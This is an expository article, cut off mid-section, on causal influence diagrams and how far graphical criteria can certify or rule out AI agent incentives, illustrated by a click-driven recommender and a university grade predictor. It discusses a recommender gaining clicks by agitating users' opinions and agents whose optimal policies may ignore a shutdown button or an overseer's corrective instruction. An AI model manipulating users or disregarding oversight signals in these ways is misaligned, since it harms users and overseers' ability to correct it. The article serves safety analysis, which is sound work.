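# How far graph-based guarantees about agent incentives can be trusted

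## Reading an agent's incentives from a causal diagram

A causal influence diagram represents a decision problem as a graph. Its nodes represent the agent's decisions, what earns it reward, and anything else relevant to the problem. An arrow into a decision shows what the agent sees before deciding, and every other arrow shows direct causal influence. AI safety researchers use these diagrams to work out which incentives a system could have, sometimes before it is built. A few theorems let them do this from the arrows alone, with no numbers.

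Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, work through the case of a content recommender. An algorithm picks posts for a user and earns reward for clicks. Its designers are happy for it to match posts to the user's interests. They do not want it to work on the user's opinions, say by showing polarising posts until the user clicks more predictably. The diagram has five nodes, joined like this:

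- original user opinions → model of original opinions → posts to show
- original user opinions → influenced user opinions
- posts to show → influenced user opinions → clicks
- posts to show → clicks

The recommender might gain by changing a user's opinions. A more emotional user may be easier to predict, so posts that stir strong feelings could raise the click rate. This effect would follow the path from posts through influenced opinions to clicks. But "gains by changing" is imprecise, because the recommender would also gain from knowing the user's opinions better, and from users who had arrived with different opinions. Neither of those is a reason to influence anyone's opinions, and the framework has a separate concept for each.

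Most of these methods were developed before anyone applied them to AI. R. A. Howard described how to value a piece of information in 1966, and he and J. E. Matheson later developed influence diagrams to help people make decisions. Judea Pearl developed the theory of causal models, and A. P. Dawid combined it with influence diagrams in 2002. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) applied the diagrams to AI systems to predict what a system would have reason to observe or control. *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) narrowed the analysis to what an agent can respond to or influence, and the 2021 paper merges the two lines of work.

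### Causal models, interventions and policies

A structural causal model consists of variables and, for each variable, a function that computes its value from its parents (the variables with arrows into it) and a private noise term. Formally, it is a tuple $\langle \mathcal{E}, \mathbf{V}, \mathbf{F}, P \rangle$, where $\mathcal{E}$ is the set of noise terms, $\mathbf{V}$ the set of variables, $\mathbf{F}$ the set of functions, and $P$ a probability distribution under which the noise terms are independent of one another. The noise is the only source of randomness, so when it is fixed at some value $\varepsilon$, every variable $W$ has a definite value, $W(\varepsilon)$.

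An intervention, written $do(X = x)$, replaces the function for $X$ with the constant $x$. The other functions stay the same, so the intervention can affect only $X$ and the variables downstream of it. $Y_x$ is the value that $Y$ would take under that intervention. A soft intervention replaces the function for $X$ with another function of the same inputs.

A causal influence diagram is a directed graph without cycles whose nodes are decisions, utilities (which have no outgoing arrows) or other variables. Arrows into a decision are called information links. Adding noise probabilities and a function for every node except the decision turns the diagram into a structural causal influence model. The agent chooses the missing function, called the policy $\pi$, which maps observations to decisions and may involve randomness. A policy completes the model into an ordinary structural causal model,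 where interventions have their usual meaning. A policy is optimal if it maximizes $\mathbb{E}_\pi[\mathcal{U}]$, the expected sum of the utility nodes.

All the definitions below assume a single decision, but that decision can be the choice of a whole policy for an agent that acts over many steps.

To make the recommender concrete with invented numbers, suppose there are two kinds of post, political and apolitical, and a hundred users, each with one of three temperaments. Temperament represents original opinions, and a user's mood after seeing a post represents influenced opinions. The chance of a click depends only on the post and the mood.

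| Users | Number | After a political post | After an apolitical post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excitable | 20 | agitated, 50% click | agitated, 40% click |
| Suggestible | 40 | agitated, 50% click | calm, 30% click |
| Placid | 40 | calm, 20% click | calm, 30% click |

The first case is a blind recommender, which has no model of its users and so cannot tell them apart. Showing everyone political posts brings in 10 + 20 + 8 = 38 clicks, while apolitical posts bring in 8 + 12 + 12 = 32, so the optimal policy is to show political posts.

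### When one variable carries information about another

Several of the criteria depend on whether learning one variable could reveal anything about another, given what the agent already knows. The graphical test for this is d-separation, which checks whether the known variables block every path between the two, including paths that run against the arrows. Any path can be broken into three-node segments, which come in three patterns.

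In a chain, information flows between the two ends until someone learns the middle node. The 2019 paper's example is a fitness tracker with the chain physical activity → step count → estimated walking distance. The distance estimate is a clue to how active the wearer is, but it adds nothing for someone who already knows the step count, because the tracker computed the estimate from that count.

A fork behaves the same way. The recommender's diagram contains one: model of original opinions ← original opinions → influenced opinions. The model is a clue to what the user will think later because the original opinions affect both, but that clue adds nothing for anyone who already knows the original opinions.

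A collider works in reverse. Pearl's example is burglar → alarm ← earthquake. Burglars and earthquakes are unrelated, so the path starts out blocked. Learning that the alarm went off opens it. If we then learn there was an earthquake, a burglar becomes less likely, because the earthquake already explains the alarm. Learning about an effect of the alarm, such as a call from the security company, also opens the path.

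A set of known variables $\mathbf{Z}$ d-separates $X$ from $Y$, written $X \perp Y \mid \mathbf{Z}$, if it blocks every path between them. $X$ and $Y$ are then independent given $\mathbf{Z}$ in every model with that graph, whatever its functions and probabilities. If any path stays open, $X$ and $Y$ are d-connected.

### Value of information and the minimal reduction

A variable has value of information if the agent could do better by seeing it before deciding. To find out, compare two versions of the model, one with an information link from $X$ to the decision $D$ and one without, and let the agent choose its best policy in each. With $\mathcal{V}^*$ for the highest attainable expected utility, $X$ has value of information when

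$$\mathcal{V}^*(\mathcal{M}_{X \not\to D}) < \mathcal{V}^*(\mathcal{M}_{X \to D}).$$

If the recommender can see each user's temperament, it keeps showing political posts to excitable and suggestible users but switches placid users to apolitical ones. It then gets 10 + 20 + 12 = 42 clicks, compared with 38 for the blind recommender, so seeing temperament is worth 4 clicks per hundred users. The definition covers only variables that are not downstream of the decision, because an agent cannot observe the effects of a choice before making it, and a link from a downstream variable back to the decision would create a cycle.

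That calculation needed the numbers. The graphical criterion does without them, and in exchange it answers a weaker question: whether the diagram *admits* the incentive, meaning that at least one model with that diagram has it. Everitt and colleagues give such a criterion for each of the four incentives, all of them proved sound and complete. A diagram admits value of information for $X$ exactly when

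$$X \not\perp \mathbf{U}^D \mid (\mathbf{Pa}^D \cup \{D\}) \setminus \{X\},$$

where $\mathbf{U}^D$ are the utilities downstream of the decision and $\mathbf{Pa}^D$ are the agent's observations. In words, $X$ must be d-connected to some utility that the agent can affect, given the decision and everything else the agent observes. The "everything else" matters, since an observation is only worth having for what it adds. By hand, an analyst marks the decision and the other observations as known, picks a utility that the decision can reach, and looks for an open path from there back to $X$.

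In the fitness tracker example, a system recommends a calorie intake and observes both the step count and the walking-distance estimate. The step count is connected to the wearer's fitness through physical activity, but the distance estimate is not, because the step count blocks its only path to physical activity. An observation that fails the criterion in this way is nonrequisite, and so is its information link.

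An agent loses nothing by ignoring nonrequisite observations, because some optimal policy uses only the requisite ones. An analyst can therefore delete every nonrequisite information link from the diagram, which gives the minimal reduction, $\mathcal{G}^{\min}$. For the fitness tracker, this removes only the arrow from estimated walking distance to calorie intake. The next two criteria apply to the minimal reduction.

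### Response incentives and value of control

A response incentive concerns what the decision depends on, whether or not the agent sees it directly. $X$ has a response incentive if every optimal policy changes its decision under some intervention on $X$. Formally, for every optimal policy there are a value $x$ and a noise setting $\varepsilon$ such that

$$D_x(\varepsilon) \neq D(\varepsilon).$$

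The intervention comes after the policy is in place, so the agent cannot plan around it. Suppose the recommender sees an accurate model of each user's temperament. Its only optimal policy is the one that earned 42 clicks. If we intervene to make a placid user excitable, the model changes too, and the recommender shows a political post instead of an apolitical one. Temperament therefore has a response incentive, even though the recommender sees only the model of it. Designers often want incentives like this. For example, an agent that should stop when someone presses its shutdown button needs a response incentive on the button.

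A diagram admits a response incentive on $X$ if and only if its minimal reduction has a directed path (one that follows the arrows) from $X$ to $D$. A change in $X$ reaches the agent along this path. The minimal reduction is the graph after trimming, which removes paths whose last step before $D$ is an observation that an optimal policy can ignore.

Value of control is about what an agent would gain if it could set a variable as it pleased. Let the agent choose a soft intervention $g^X$ along with its policy, and write $\mathcal{M}_{g^X}$ for the model after that intervention. $X$ has value of control when

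$$\max_{g^X} \mathcal{V}^*(\mathcal{M}_{g^X}) > \mathcal{V}^*(\mathcal{M}).$$

If the blind recommender could control users' moods, it would agitate all hundred users, show them political posts and get 50 clicks instead of 38. The criterion for such a gain from controlling $X$ is a directed path from $X$ to a utility node in the minimal reduction. The path may run through the decision. For example, a firmware update that makes the step count more accurate benefits the calorie recommender only because it leads to better recommendations.

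Value of control does not depend on what the agent can do. Carey and colleagues point out that a chess program would always have this kind of incentive for its opponent to resign immediately, even though it cannot make that happen. Likewise, the recommender would benefit if its users had been more excitable to begin with, but nothing it posts can change the opinions they arrived with.

### Instrumental control incentives

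The recommender's designers have a narrower worry, that the system's own choice of posts gets more clicks because of how the posts change opinions. The posts also affect clicks directly, so changing the posts and counting the clicks would mix the two effects. The definition separates them with a nested counterfactual, an intervention that sets a variable to the value it would have in another hypothetical.

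The blind recommender shows everyone political posts. Sixty users end up agitated and forty calm, and there are 38 clicks. If every user had seen an apolitical post instead, only the twenty excitable users would have been agitated. We write $O_d$ for the users' moods in this hypothetical case, where $d$ is the apolitical post.

We now combine those moods with political posts. Nothing changes for the excitable and placid users, because their mood is the same after either post. The forty suggestible users see a political post while in the calm mood that an apolitical post would have left them in, a combination that no choice by the recommender could produce. Calm users click on political posts 20% of the time, so this group yields 8 clicks instead of 20. The total is 10 + 8 + 8 = 26.

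That total is the value of $\mathcal{U}_{O_d}$, the utility if the opinion alone had responded to a different post. The drop from 38 to 26 is the part of the recommender's utility that comes from its effect on opinion. Actually switching to apolitical posts would have given 32, because calm users click more readily on apolitical posts and this direct effect offsets some of the loss.

An instrumental control incentive on $X$ is present when, for every optimal policy $\pi^*$,

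$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[\,\mathcal{U} - \mathcal{U}_{X_d} \mid \mathbf{pa}^D\,] \neq 0,$$

where $\mathbf{pa}^D$ is what the agent has observed and $d$ is some alternative decision. For the blind recommender the difference is 38 − 26 = 12 clicks per hundred users, so the incentive is there. For the recommender that knows temperaments, it shows up only when the user is suggestible. The optimal policy then shows a political post, with a 50% chance of a click, and calming the user while leaving the post in place would cut that to 20%.

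Everitt, Fox and colleagues offer another way to picture the definition in *Incentives from a causal perspective*. They suppose that the agent has two copies of its decision, one that affects the world only through $X$ and one that affects it in all other ways. There is an instrumental control incentive on $X$ if the first copy affects utility.

The criterion uses the original diagram, with no trimming. It admits an instrumental control incentive on $X$ if and only if it has a directed path from the decision to a utility node that passes through $X$, or ends there:

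$$D \dashrightarrow X \dashrightarrow U.$$

Side effects do not count as this kind of incentive. Even if every optimal policy changes a variable in the same way, the incentive is absent when no path leads from that variable to a utility node, because the agent gains nothing by the change. *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models* (Carey, 2024) later added a separate concept, the impact incentive, which covers an agent's influence on a variable whether or not that influence serves its utility.

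### The recommender and the grade predictor

The recommender's diagram has one information link, from the model of the user's original opinions to the posts. The model and clicks are connected by a fork at the original opinions, which influence both the model and the user's later opinions, and the later opinions affect clicks. The recommender does not observe the original opinions, so this path is not blocked. The link is therefore requisite, and the minimal reduction is the same as the diagram.

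The other example from the 2021 paper is a model that predicts the university grades of applicants. The university wants accurate predictions, and it does not want the model to treat applicants differently by race or gender. The model sees each applicant's gender and high school. In this hypothetical population, race affects which high school a student attends, the school affects the quality of their education, and education affects their grade. Gender affects none of these. The reward is accuracy, which depends on the predicted grade and the actual one. In arrows:

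- race → high school → education → grade → accuracy
- high school → predicted grade → accuracy
- gender → predicted grade

The two information links to check run from high school and gender to the predicted grade. High school is connected to accuracy through education and grade, so its link stays. Gender has two routes to accuracy. One runs through the predicted grade and is blocked because the decision counts as known. The other exists because the predicted grade is also a collider between gender and high school, so knowing it opens a path from gender to high school and on to education. But high school is also observed, which blocks this path. Gender is therefore nonrequisite, and the minimal reduction omits its link.

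Once the graph is trimmed, we can read the agent's incentives by following the arrows. The table lists which incentives each diagram admits. A dash means the definition does not apply.

| Variable | Value of information | Response incentive | Value of control | Instrumental control incentive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Recommender* | | | | |
| Original opinions | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Model of original opinions | yes | yes | yes | no |
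| Influenced opinions | – | no | yes | yes |
| Clicks | – | – | yes | yes |
| *Grade predictor* | | | | |
| Race | no | yes | yes | no |
| Gender | no | no | no | no |
| High school | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Education | yes | no | yes | no |
| Grade | yes | no | yes | no |
| Accuracy | – | – | yes | yes |

The main concern with the recommender is its instrumental control incentive on influenced opinions, which depends on posts affecting opinions and opinions affecting the reward. Designers can do little about how posts affect opinions, but they choose the reward. Everitt and colleagues propose rewarding the system for *predicted* clicks, using a separately trained model of the user's preferences. This removes the path from influenced opinions to the reward, and with it the incentive. The system still has reason to find posts that the user would like, because predicted clicks lie on a path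 from its decision to the reward. However, the predictions have to be about the original user, without the effect of earlier posts. One way to get them is to train the model to predict how many clicks each post would receive if the user saw it on its own.

The grade predictor does not take race as an input, and race has no value of information because it adds nothing about the grade once the high school is known. Yet the diagram admits a response incentive on race, because the path from race through high school to the predicted grade remains in the minimal reduction. Under counterfactual fairness, a decision is unfair if it would have been different had the person's race been different. The 2021 paper proves that a sensitive attribute has a response incentive exactly when every optimal policy is counterfactually unfair. The diagram rules out a response incentive on gender. A predictor could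 still treat men and women differently, since gender is among its inputs, but it could be optimal without doing so.

The paper's redesign stops the model from seeing the high school. Race then has no path to the predicted grade, so the response incentive disappears. However, race now has value of information, because it is informative about the grade when the high school is hidden. A predictor that gained access to race, for instance through another input correlated with it, could use it to improve its predictions.

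## What the theorems promise and what they leave open

In the table of incentives, "no" means that no model with the diagram has the incentive, and "yes" means that at least one does. This follows from two properties that Everitt and colleagues prove for their criteria. A criterion is sound if, whenever it rules out an incentive, no model with that diagram has it. It is complete if it rules out every incentive that the arrows alone are enough to rule out, so that any incentive it doesn't rule out occurs in at least one model with that diagram.

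### Why a missing path is decisive

The soundness proof for instrumental control incentives is short and covers any model with the diagram and any policy, good or bad. If no directed path runs from the decision through $X$ to a utility node, then either no directed path runs from the decision to $X$ or none runs from $X$ to a utility node.

Suppose the gap comes before $X$, so that $X$ is not downstream of the decision. Switching to an alternative decision $d$ then leaves $X$ as it was, and $X_d(\varepsilon) = X(\varepsilon)$ at every noise setting. Setting $X$ to $X_d$ changes nothing, so utility stays the same too. Now suppose the gap comes after $X$, so that no utility node is downstream of $X$. Setting $X$ to any value at all leaves utility unchanged, and $X_d(\varepsilon)$ is one such value. Either way,

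$$\mathcal{U}_{X_d}(\varepsilon) = \mathcal{U}(\varepsilon) \quad \text{for every } \varepsilon,$$

and the expected difference in the definition is zero whatever the agent has observed.

The equality holds at each noise setting separately, so it does not rely on gains in some cases balancing losses in others. The proof uses only the absence of certain arrows, so the equality holds however large the effects are and can fail only if the diagram leaves out an arrow that should be there.

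### Why a path proves so little

A single model with the incentive is enough to prove completeness, and Everitt and colleagues choose a very convenient one. They take a path $D = Z^0 \to Z^1 \to \dots \to Z^n = U$ that goes through $X$. The agent chooses 0 or 1, each later variable on the path copies the one before it, and everything else in the diagram is fixed at 0. The only optimal policy is to choose 1, which gives a utility of 1. If $X$ instead took the value it would have had after a choice of 0, the variables after it would copy that 0 and utility would be 0, so the agent's influence on $X$ is worth 1.

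On the recommender's diagram, this gives a world where the post determines the user's opinion and the opinion determines the click. The diagram still has an arrow from posts directly to clicks, but the function for clicks doesn't use it. Every user also starts with the same opinions. The theorem doesn't require any real recommender to work this way, and none does.

An arrow allows an effect without requiring one, so the same diagram also has models without the incentive. If utility is constant, for instance, nothing the agent does can affect it. A diagram can therefore never establish that an incentive is present. In *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024), Ward and colleagues find that the same path criterion works for a formal definition of intention. They prove completeness in the same way, with a model where utility depends only on one variable and that variable depends only on the decision.

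The proof for value of information takes more work. If $X$ is d-connected to the utility, some model makes the two dependent, but that dependence may not help the agent choose. For example, suppose a coin flip adds a dollar to the agent's winnings on heads, whatever the agent does. Seeing the coin would help the agent predict its winnings but not make a better decision. The proof must therefore also show that in some model $X$ is useful for the decision. Everitt and colleagues point out that T. D. Nielsen and F. V. Jensen skipped this step in an attempted proof from 1999.

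Their own proof uses a construction similar to a cipher. In the simplest version, the agent must name a hidden random bit. It observes $X$, another random bit, and $W$, which equals 1 if $X$ and the hidden bit differ and 0 if they match. Neither observation helps alone, but together they reveal the hidden bit. Seeing $X$ as well as $W$ therefore raises the attainable payoff from 0.5 to 1.

*MONA* (2025) describes a way to train agents to optimise one step at a time, with an approval signal to account for longer-term consequences. Its theorem states that an ordinary reinforcement learning agent has a control incentive on all later states and rewards, while a MONA agent has none on those beyond the current step. Because the proof uses the path criterion, it guarantees, given the diagram, that the MONA agent lacks those incentives. For the ordinary agent, it shows only that the diagram admits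 the incentives, not that the agent has them.

Carey writes in his thesis that it has not yet been established how often a system has an incentive that its diagram admits. He suggests adapting Meek's 1995 result that d-connected variables are dependent in almost all models with a given graph. Arguments of this kind use the fact that two variables joined by an open path are independent only if the model's probabilities satisfy a polynomial equation. Unless every choice of probabilities satisfies that equation, its solutions have zero volume in the space of possible choices, much as a curve has no area on a sheet of paper.

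Richens and Everitt apply this method to influence diagrams in *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024) and show that certain conditions hold for almost all decision tasks. But their theorem is about what an agent must have learned about its environment to cope with changes in it. Carey's question still appears to be open. One difficulty is that incentives are defined by optimal policies, which may stay the same when the probabilities change, so the value of information can be zero over whole ranges of probabilities. Effects along different paths can also cancel out.

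Even an "almost always" result would not show how strong an incentive is. Carey lists this as a limitation of the criteria, as do Everitt and colleagues. The blind recommender gained 12 clicks per hundred users through its effect on their moods, but its diagram would have been the same if it had gained only a thousandth of a click.

### Optimal policies that respond anyway

We can also read too much into a "no". A response incentive requires every optimal policy to respond, so its absence means only that at least one optimal policy does not respond.

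Suppose an agent sees the gender of the person tossing a fair coin and gets a point for correctly guessing the result. The diagram is gender → guess → point ← coin. The guess blocks the only path from gender to the point, so gender is nonrequisite and the diagram admits no response incentive on it. Always guessing heads earns half a point on average, and so does guessing heads for women and tails for men. Both policies are optimal, but an intervention on gender would change the guess only under the second.

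The soundness proof for response incentives shows how to turn an optimal policy that responds into one that does not. We pick one possible value for each nonrequisite observation and have the agent always act as if it had seen that value. For the coin guesser, we could pick "woman", which turns "heads for women, tails for men" into "heads for everyone". The agent loses nothing by the change. But the proof only shows that the second policy exists, and nothing in the diagram would make a training process select it over the first.

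The grade predictor is in the same position with gender. A university that wants to be sure the predictor cannot respond to gender should remove gender and anything it affects from the inputs. If the untrimmed diagram has no directed path from $X$ to the decision, no policy, good or bad, can respond to $X$.

Designers who want the agent to respond, as with a shutdown button, have the opposite worry, that it may not. In *Toward a Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Insoluble Decision Problems*, Carey, Lee and Evans (2024) consider a corrective instruction from a human overseer. If the instruction cannot reach the agent through an observation that is useful for its decision, some optimal policies ignore it. Even a response incentive confirmed numerically would give only partial reassurance. The definition requires only that the decision change in some way under some intervention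 and some noise setting, so an agent that worked faster whenever someone pressed the shutdown button would satisfy it.

The guarantee is stronger when the graph rules out an instrumental control incentive. The soundness proof starts from an arbitrary policy, so the result holds for every policy, optimal or not.

### Side effects and impact incentives

That guarantee is about what the agent gains, and an agent can change a variable without gaining from it. Suppose the blind recommender now earns its reward from predicted clicks. The predictor forecasts 35 clicks per hundred users for political posts and 30 for apolitical ones, so the recommender shows everyone political posts. The forty suggestible users become agitated, whereas apolitical posts would have left them calm. The recommender still has no instrumental control incentive on mood, because their agitation adds nothing to its reward.

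Carey's impact incentive covers cases like this. It compares the agent with a baseline policy, such as always showing apolitical posts. There is an impact incentive on $X$ if every optimal policy moves $X$ more than a chosen distance from its value under the baseline, on a chosen distance measure. A diagram admits an impact incentive on $X$ exactly when $X$ and some utility node are both downstream of the decision. $X$ does not need a path to the utility.

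$X$ can fail this test in two ways, one more reassuring than the other. If $X$ is not downstream of the decision, no policy can affect it. If $X$ is downstream of the decision but no utility is, every policy is optimal, including the baseline. The agent then has no incentive to leave the baseline or to stay with it, so, like the coin guesser, it could do anything.

Designers can limit side effects by penalising the agent for moving a variable away from its baseline. The penalty is part of the utility, so it creates a path from the decision through the variable to a utility node, and with it an instrumental control incentive. Designers intend this incentive, which gives the agent a reason to keep the variable at its baseline. Carey thinks this approach suits designers who want a recommender to protect users from other people's political manipulation. If they only want the recommender itself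 not to manipulate anyone, and do not mind opinions drifting, he suggests removing the instrumental control incentive instead.

Harm that counts as a side effect may still be closely tied to the agent's objective. Carey describes Paul Christiano's example of a system that learns to estimate the reward each action will bring and takes the action with the highest estimate. If we draw the actual reward as the utility node, the future state lies on a path to it, and the diagram admits an instrumental control incentive on that state. If we draw the estimate as the utility node, the incentive disappears, because the estimate depends only on the current state and the action. Influence on the future state now counts as a side effect, although the system behaves identically.

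*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) avoids the problem by defining incentives for influence to include accidental side effects. This definition is more cautious, but it no longer distinguishes an agent that benefits from changing people from one that changes them incidentally.

### Agents that fall short of the optimum

Trained agents are often only nearly optimal, and some of the results tolerate this better than others. If the coin instead lands heads 51% of the time, always guessing heads becomes the only optimal policy, so no optimal policy responds to gender. But an agent can base every guess on gender and still be nearly optimal. If half the people are women, guessing heads for women and tails for men earns 0.50 points on average, compared with 0.51 for always guessing heads.

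A nearly optimal agent can also fail to respond to information that every optimal policy uses. The recommender could get at most 38 clicks without using temperaments and 42 when it could see them. A recommender that gets 40 clicks must therefore be using temperament, while one that gets 37 might be ignoring it. More generally, an agent must be using an observation if its shortfall from the optimum is smaller than that observation's value of information. Applying this rule requires numerical values for both quantities, which the diagram does not supply.

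The absence of an instrumental control incentive holds even if the agent falls short of optimal, but it concerns only the utility in the diagram. A recommender that learned to agitate users when it was rewarded for real clicks might keep doing so after a switch to predicted clicks. The theorem guarantees only that their agitation no longer increases its reward.

### Several decisions

When an agent makes several decisions, its incentives at one can depend on what it chooses at the others. Carey's example is a combination lock that opens at 9, 9. The agent chooses the first number, then the second, and gets a utility of 1 if the lock opens. If it chooses 9 first, it has an instrumental control incentive on the setting of the second number, because only a 9 will open the lock. If it chooses 8 first, the second number makes no difference, so it has no such incentive.

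Carey therefore separates four versions of each incentive, according to which policies at the other decisions it is present under:

1. every policy;
2. every optimal policy;
3. at least one optimal policy;
4. at least one policy of any kind.

Each version implies the ones below it. The incentive on the second number of the lock exists under every optimal policy but not under every policy, so it meets every version except the strictest.

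The single-decision criteria can still rule out response, instrumental control and impact incentives in all four versions. If we treat every decision except one as an ordinary variable, the agent's behavior at the other decisions is just another function in the model, and soundness covers every function. A finding that the graph permits an incentive is harder to extend, because the model that proves completeness might require the agent to act foolishly at its other decisions.

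For value of information, there is a complete criterion that covers many diagrams with several decisions. van Merwijk, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *A Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Soluble Influence Diagrams*, prove it for diagrams that are *soluble*. To test for this, give each decision $D_i$ an extra parent $\Pi_i$, which represents the rule the agent follows there. The diagram is soluble if we can order the decisions so that, for every $i$,

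$$\Pi_{<i} \perp \mathbf{U}(D_i) \mid \mathbf{Fa}(D_i).$$

Here $\Pi_{<i}$ are the rules for earlier decisions, $\mathbf{U}(D_i)$ are the utilities downstream of $D_i$, and $\mathbf{Fa}(D_i)$ is $D_i$ together with its observations. The condition means that the agent can always find its best choice from what it sees, without knowing which rules it followed earlier. An agent that remembers everything meets it, and so does one that forgets only what it no longer needs. When it holds, we can solve for the last decision first and work backwards.

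The criterion applies trimming repeatedly. Each step deletes one nonrequisite information link and rechecks the others, because one deletion can make another link nonrequisite. The process stops when every remaining link is requisite, and the order of deletions does not affect the result. The diagram admits value of information for $X$ at a decision exactly when the link from $X$ to that decision remains.

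Completeness was the hard part of the proof, because the old construction fails when a later decision can make an earlier one unnecessary. Suppose an agent makes two decisions, sees the same random bit $X$ at both, and gets a point if its final choice equals $X$. The construction requires the agent to copy $X$ at the first decision and pass it on. But the agent can ignore $X$ at the first decision and still get the point by reading it at the second.

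Van Merwijk and colleagues fix this by adding a second task. We can picture it as two sealed envelopes, numbered 0 and 1, that each contain a random bit. At the first decision, the agent picks an envelope to open. At the second, it names an envelope and the bit inside. It gets one point if the bit is right and another if the envelope's number equals $X$. To be sure of both points, the agent must open the envelope whose number is $X$, so it must see $X$ at the first decision. If it cannot, it can average at most 1.75 points.

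The theorem does not apply to an agent's observations of its own past decisions. Suppose an agent makes two choices that both affect its utility, and it sees the first before making the second. The link between them passes the test, but seeing the first choice has no value to the agent, because it could have chosen the best pair in advance.

Remembering a decision can be valuable if the decision carries information that the agent has since lost. In an example from Carey and colleagues, an agent sees the result of a coin toss and makes a first choice. It then makes a second choice that should match the coin, but can see only its first choice. By using that choice as a note to itself, it can win every time instead of half the time. The diagram is insoluble because the agent can use the note only if it knows how its first choice encoded the result. The example shows that this diagram admits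 value of information, which no earlier criterion could settle.

Carey and colleagues extend this to a class of diagrams that includes some insoluble ones. In this class, every decision can affect the outcome, every observation is informative given the others at the same decision, and the diagram meets a more technical condition on open paths. They prove that each observation then has value in at least one model. The main obstacle is that information can reach a decision by another route. In one of their examples, the agent can infer a hidden bit at another decision and pass it along, which makes the observation under study redundant. They solve this by making the hidden message two bits long and allowing only one bit to be sent from the other decision.

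For insoluble diagrams in general, the problem is still open. Lee and Bareinboim's 2020 criterion can show that some observations have no value, but no one has proved it complete. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise gives a sufficient condition for treating observations as dispensable. Van Merwijk and colleagues leave extending their methods to response and instrumental control incentives for future work. These gaps can only cause false alarms, where a worthless observation is treated as possibly valuable, because a sound criterion never rules out a valuable observation even if it is incomplete.

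### What each reading supports

The table assumes that the diagram is correct and, except in the last two rows, that there is a single decision.

| What the diagram contains | What follows | What does not follow |
|---|---|---|
| No directed path from the decision through $X$ to a utility | Under every policy, the decision's effect on utility through $X$ is zero | The agent leaves $X$ alone |
| A directed path from the decision through $X$ to a utility | Some model has an instrumental control incentive on $X$ | This system has the incentive, or has a strong one |
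| $X$ not downstream of the decision | No policy affects $X$ | The agent would not benefit if $X$ changed |
| $X$ downstream of the decision, but no utility downstream of it | Some optimal policy leaves $X$ at its baseline | The agent follows that policy |
| $X$ and a utility both downstream of the decision | In some model, every optimal policy moves $X$ away from a baseline | This agent moves $X$, or benefits from moving it |
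| No directed path from $X$ to the decision in the full diagram | No policy responds to $X$ | The decision is uncorrelated with $X$ |
| A directed path from $X$ to the decision in the full diagram but not in the minimal reduction | At least one optimal policy does not respond to $X$ | The trained agent does not respond to $X$ |
| A directed path from $X$ to the decision in the minimal reduction | In some model, every optimal policy responds to $X$ | This agent responds to $X$, or responds as its designers want |
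| A nonrequisite observation | The best attainable utility is the same without it | The agent does not use it |
| A requisite observation | It has value of information in some model | It has value in this system |
| No directed path from $X$ to a utility in the minimal reduction | Control over $X$ would not raise the best attainable utility | A change in $X$ could not affect a suboptimal agent's utility |
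| A directed path from $X$ to a utility in the minimal reduction | $X$ has value of control in some model | The agent is able to influence $X$ |
| Several decisions, with the criterion for a response, instrumental control or impact incentive unmet when the other decisions count as ordinary variables | The incentive is absent at this decision, whatever the agent does at the others | The agent has no such incentive at its other decisions |
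| An insoluble diagram, with an information link that no known test rules out | The observation's value is undecided, unless a result such as that of Carey and colleagues covers the diagram | Some model gives the observation value |

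## When effects along different paths cancel

A variable can carry no incentive even if it lies on a directed path from the decision to a utility node and every arrow on that path represents a real effect. This happens if the variable raises the agent's utility along one path and lowers it by the same amount along another.

Researchers who infer causal graphs from data face the same difficulty, and many of their methods deal with it by assuming *faithfulness*. A distribution is faithful to a graph if it has no independences beyond those the graph forces. D-separated variables are always independent, and faithfulness adds the converse, that d-connected variables are always dependent.

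### Three variables and two paths

Uhler, Raskutti and colleagues (2013), in *Geometry of the Faithfulness Assumption in Causal Inference*, show how faithfulness can fail in a very small model. Each variable is a weighted sum of its parents plus independent, normally distributed noise with variance 1:

$$X_1 = \varepsilon_1, \qquad X_2 = a_{12}X_1 + \varepsilon_2, \qquad X_3 = a_{13}X_1 + a_{23}X_2 + \varepsilon_3.$$

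Substituting the equation for $X_2$ into the one for $X_3$ gives $X_3 = (a_{13} + a_{12}a_{23})X_1$ plus noise that has nothing to do with $X_1$. The covariance is therefore

$$\mathrm{cov}(X_1, X_3) = a_{13} + a_{12}a_{23}.$$

The direct path contributes its own weight to the covariance, and the path through $X_2$ contributes the product of its two weights. *Homeostasis and the Faithless Foundations of Causal Inference* (Weinberger, 2023) discusses the case of someone who exercises and then eats more. Let $X_1$ be exercise, $X_2$ food eaten and $X_3$ weight gained. If $a_{13} = -0.5$, $a_{12} = 1$ and $a_{23} = 0.5$, the covariance is zero, and exercise and weight gain are independent even though all three arrows represent real effects. Exercise and weight gain are dependent again if we compare only people who eat the same amount.

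Cancellation can also hide a different arrow in the same graph, the one between $X_1$ and $X_2$. If $a_{12} = a_{13}a_{23}$, then $X_1$ and $X_2$ are independent given $X_3$, because conditioning on the collider $X_3$ creates a second dependence between them that exactly offsets the one from the arrow.

Faithfulness can also fail when no effects cancel. *Faithfulness, Coordination and Causal Coincidences* (Weinberger 2017) gives an example from the philosopher Michael McDermott, in which a dog bites off a terrorist's right thumb, so the terrorist sets off a bomb with his left hand. The bite affects how he presses the trigger, and pressing the trigger causes the explosion, but the bomb would also have gone off without the bite. Something similar could happen with a recommender if its posts changed only what users were angry about, while clicks depended only on how angry they were. Posts would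 affect opinions and opinions would affect clicks, but the recommender would gain no clicks by changing opinions in this way.

### When an incentive cancels

Some cancellations leave an instrumental control incentive in place. The blind recommender's political posts gained it 12 clicks per hundred users through their effect on mood, but only 6 overall. If calm users clicked on apolitical posts 37.5% of the time instead of 30%, both kinds of post would bring in 38 clicks, and swapping one for the other in an experiment would not change the number of clicks. Political posts would still gain 12 clicks through mood, so the incentive would remain.

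For the incentive to vanish, effects have to cancel among the routes that run through mood itself. Suppose the recommender chooses the opening post of a feed that always goes on to show one political post and one sports post. A provocative opener agitates the forty suggestible users in every hundred, while a bland one leaves them calm, and the two openers get equally many clicks themselves. Agitation raises a user's chance of clicking on the political post by $a$ and lowers the chance of clicking on the sports post by $b$. The provocative opener's gain through mood, in clicks per hundred users, is then

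$$40(a - b).$$

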